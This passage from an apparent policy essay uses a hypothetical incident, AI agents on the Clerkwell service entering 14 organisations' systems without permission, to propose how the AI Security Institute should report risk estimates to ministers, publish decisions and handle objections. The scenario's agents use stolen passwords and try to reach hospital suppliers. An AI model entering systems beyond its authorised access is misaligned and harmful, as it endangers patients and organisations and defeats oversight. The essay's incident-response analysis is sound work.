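The last entry protects against a temporary precaution that nobody remembers to lift. The record also separates AISI's estimate from the judgement that the chance is "too high", which belongs to ministers. At 10.15am the health secretary makes a public statement:

> This morning I decided to disconnect hospitals in England from Clerkwell. Other ministers have disconnected their departments, and we have asked councils to do the same. AI agents on the service have entered the systems of 14 organisations without permission. The AI Security Institute estimates a roughly three in ten chance that they will enter a hospital's systems by tomorrow morning. It is not very sure of this, because some records are missing. The institute did not tell us what to do. I thought the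 risk to patients was too high to accept when hospitals can work without this service for two days. We have not asked the company to stop the service for everyone, because thousands of businesses depend on it, but we are keeping that under review. If you have an appointment today, please go to it as normal, although you may have to wait longer. If your organisation uses Clerkwell, follow the instructions on the National Cyber Security Centre's website now. I will give another update this afternoon.

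A restaurant owner whose bookings depend on Clerkwell can see that the service is still running and why. Someone who thinks the health secretary has overreacted can argue with the health secretary instead of attacking AISI's analysts. The practical advice at the end follows the European exercises, where officials thought specific information for the people most at risk was more useful than a broad warning or silence.

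### From the next report to the review

At 10.30am the hospital confirms that its second check is switched on. The dissenting analyst lowers their estimate to 35%, and ministers decide not to seek suspension. At 1pm AISI reports that the agents have not entered any new organisations. The missing logs arrive at 7pm, an hour late, and show that the agents tried to enter two hospital suppliers and failed. AISI lowers its estimate to "highly unlikely". Ministers let the disconnection lapse the next morning, after the provider has blocked the agents and everyone has changed the stolen passwords.

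No hospital suffered an intrusion, so a newspaper calls the disconnection a £15 million panic. Two weeks later, reviewers have to judge the decision by what ministers knew at 9.50am on Tuesday. They can check whether AISI's reasoning was competent, but they can't tell whether disconnection prevented an intrusion, because on AISI's figures there was about a 70% chance of no intrusion even without it.

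The reviewers can learn more from the delays. They find that the provider saw unusual logins at 2.40am but had no number to call, and that AISI still has no list of companies that supply hospitals. They ask the Cabinet Office to fix both problems within a month. They also publish AISI's note, without the hospital's name or details of its login system.

### Which steps have evidence behind them?

The procedure as a whole is a proposal. Experiments or real cases support some of its steps, but others rest mainly on an argument about who should be accountable.

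| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Put numbers beside probability words | Evidence from repeated experiments with the public and some with officials |
| Explain whether waiting would help | Some evidence, from an experiment in which American officials made fictional decisions |
| Check the provider's account independently | Some evidence, from the European exercises |
| Agree thresholds and contacts before a crisis | Participants in exercises asked for thresholds, and the Medicare breach shows the cost of a poor channel. Nobody has measured the benefit |
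| Give practical information to those most exposed | Officials in exercises preferred it. The effect on the public is untested |
| Report dissent with its reason | Proposal, supported by cases such as the search for bin Laden |
| Describe options without recommending one | Proposal, based on democratic accountability |
| Publish a record that names who decided | Proposal, adapted from written directions on public spending |

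An inexpensive test would be to run the Clerkwell incident as an exercise with several groups of officials, giving half of them the good note and half the bad one, to see whether they make different decisions and can explain them afterwards. AISI already knows how to organise such exercises.

### Objections

People can prepare the note's headings, contacts and likely options in advance, which leaves less work for officials who might say they have no time for it during an incident. Chatham House, a think tank on international affairs, similarly argues that ready-made tools let governments act quickly because they do not have to negotiate them during the emergency. In Australia, the longest delays came before AI specialists in government had heard about the breach, so a good template would not have affected them.

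The objection is much stronger if the agents could reach a hospital in ten minutes. No minister could read a note in that time, so ministers would have to decide beforehand. They could authorise hospitals to disconnect a service on their own if, for example, the NCSC confirmed that the service's agents had entered two public bodies without permission. The American agencies similarly recommend that developers plan responses to defined scenarios and automate their enforcement. Ministers would still answer for the rule, including any false alarms it caused, and should test it in exercises and renew it regularly.

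Even a careful list of options can steer the choice. Marketing researchers have known since the 1980s that people tend to favour the middle of three options, which in the Clerkwell case was disconnecting public bodies. AISI could have made disconnection look drastic by leaving out suspension. It can't remove this influence entirely, but it can let ministers choose the options, describe each by its effect on the same risk and mention any it has not assessed. Disconnecting only hospitals and their suppliers might have achieved almost as much at a lower cost. AISI admitted that it had not assessed this option, so a minister could ask the health service for a list of suppliers.

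Ministers may want to know what AISI would do. This is a fair request, and AISI can give a conditional answer: "If you want to bring the chance below 20%, you need to disconnect public bodies by 11am, because monitoring won't do it." But AISI is badly placed to make the formal recommendation, because it does not know what harm suspension would cause or whether a hostile state is involved. Players in RAND's exercises wanted completely different responses depending on who they thought was responsible. The officials who combine the advice for COBR can recommend an option, which ministers can accept or reject.

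The hardest objection is that publication helps attackers. If a gang were directing the agents, it could use the fact that one council shares a login system with a hospital. The agents might also be able to read a government website. AISI and the NCSC should therefore agree which details to withhold and when to review that decision. This is a reason to delay parts of the technical note, but not to hide who made the decision or why. An attacker will notice that hospitals have disconnected, whether or not the health secretary announces it.

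Governments may not be able to keep an incident quiet. According to Information Age, Australian government staff worried during the Medicare affair that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. With 14 victims and 40,000 business customers, the Clerkwell story would probably be public by lunchtime. If ministers had said nothing by then, people would first hear about the risk to hospitals from the company or rumours. A reasonable rule would be to publish the decision and the estimate on the same day, and the rest of the note once the NCSC confirms that the weaknesses it describes are gone.
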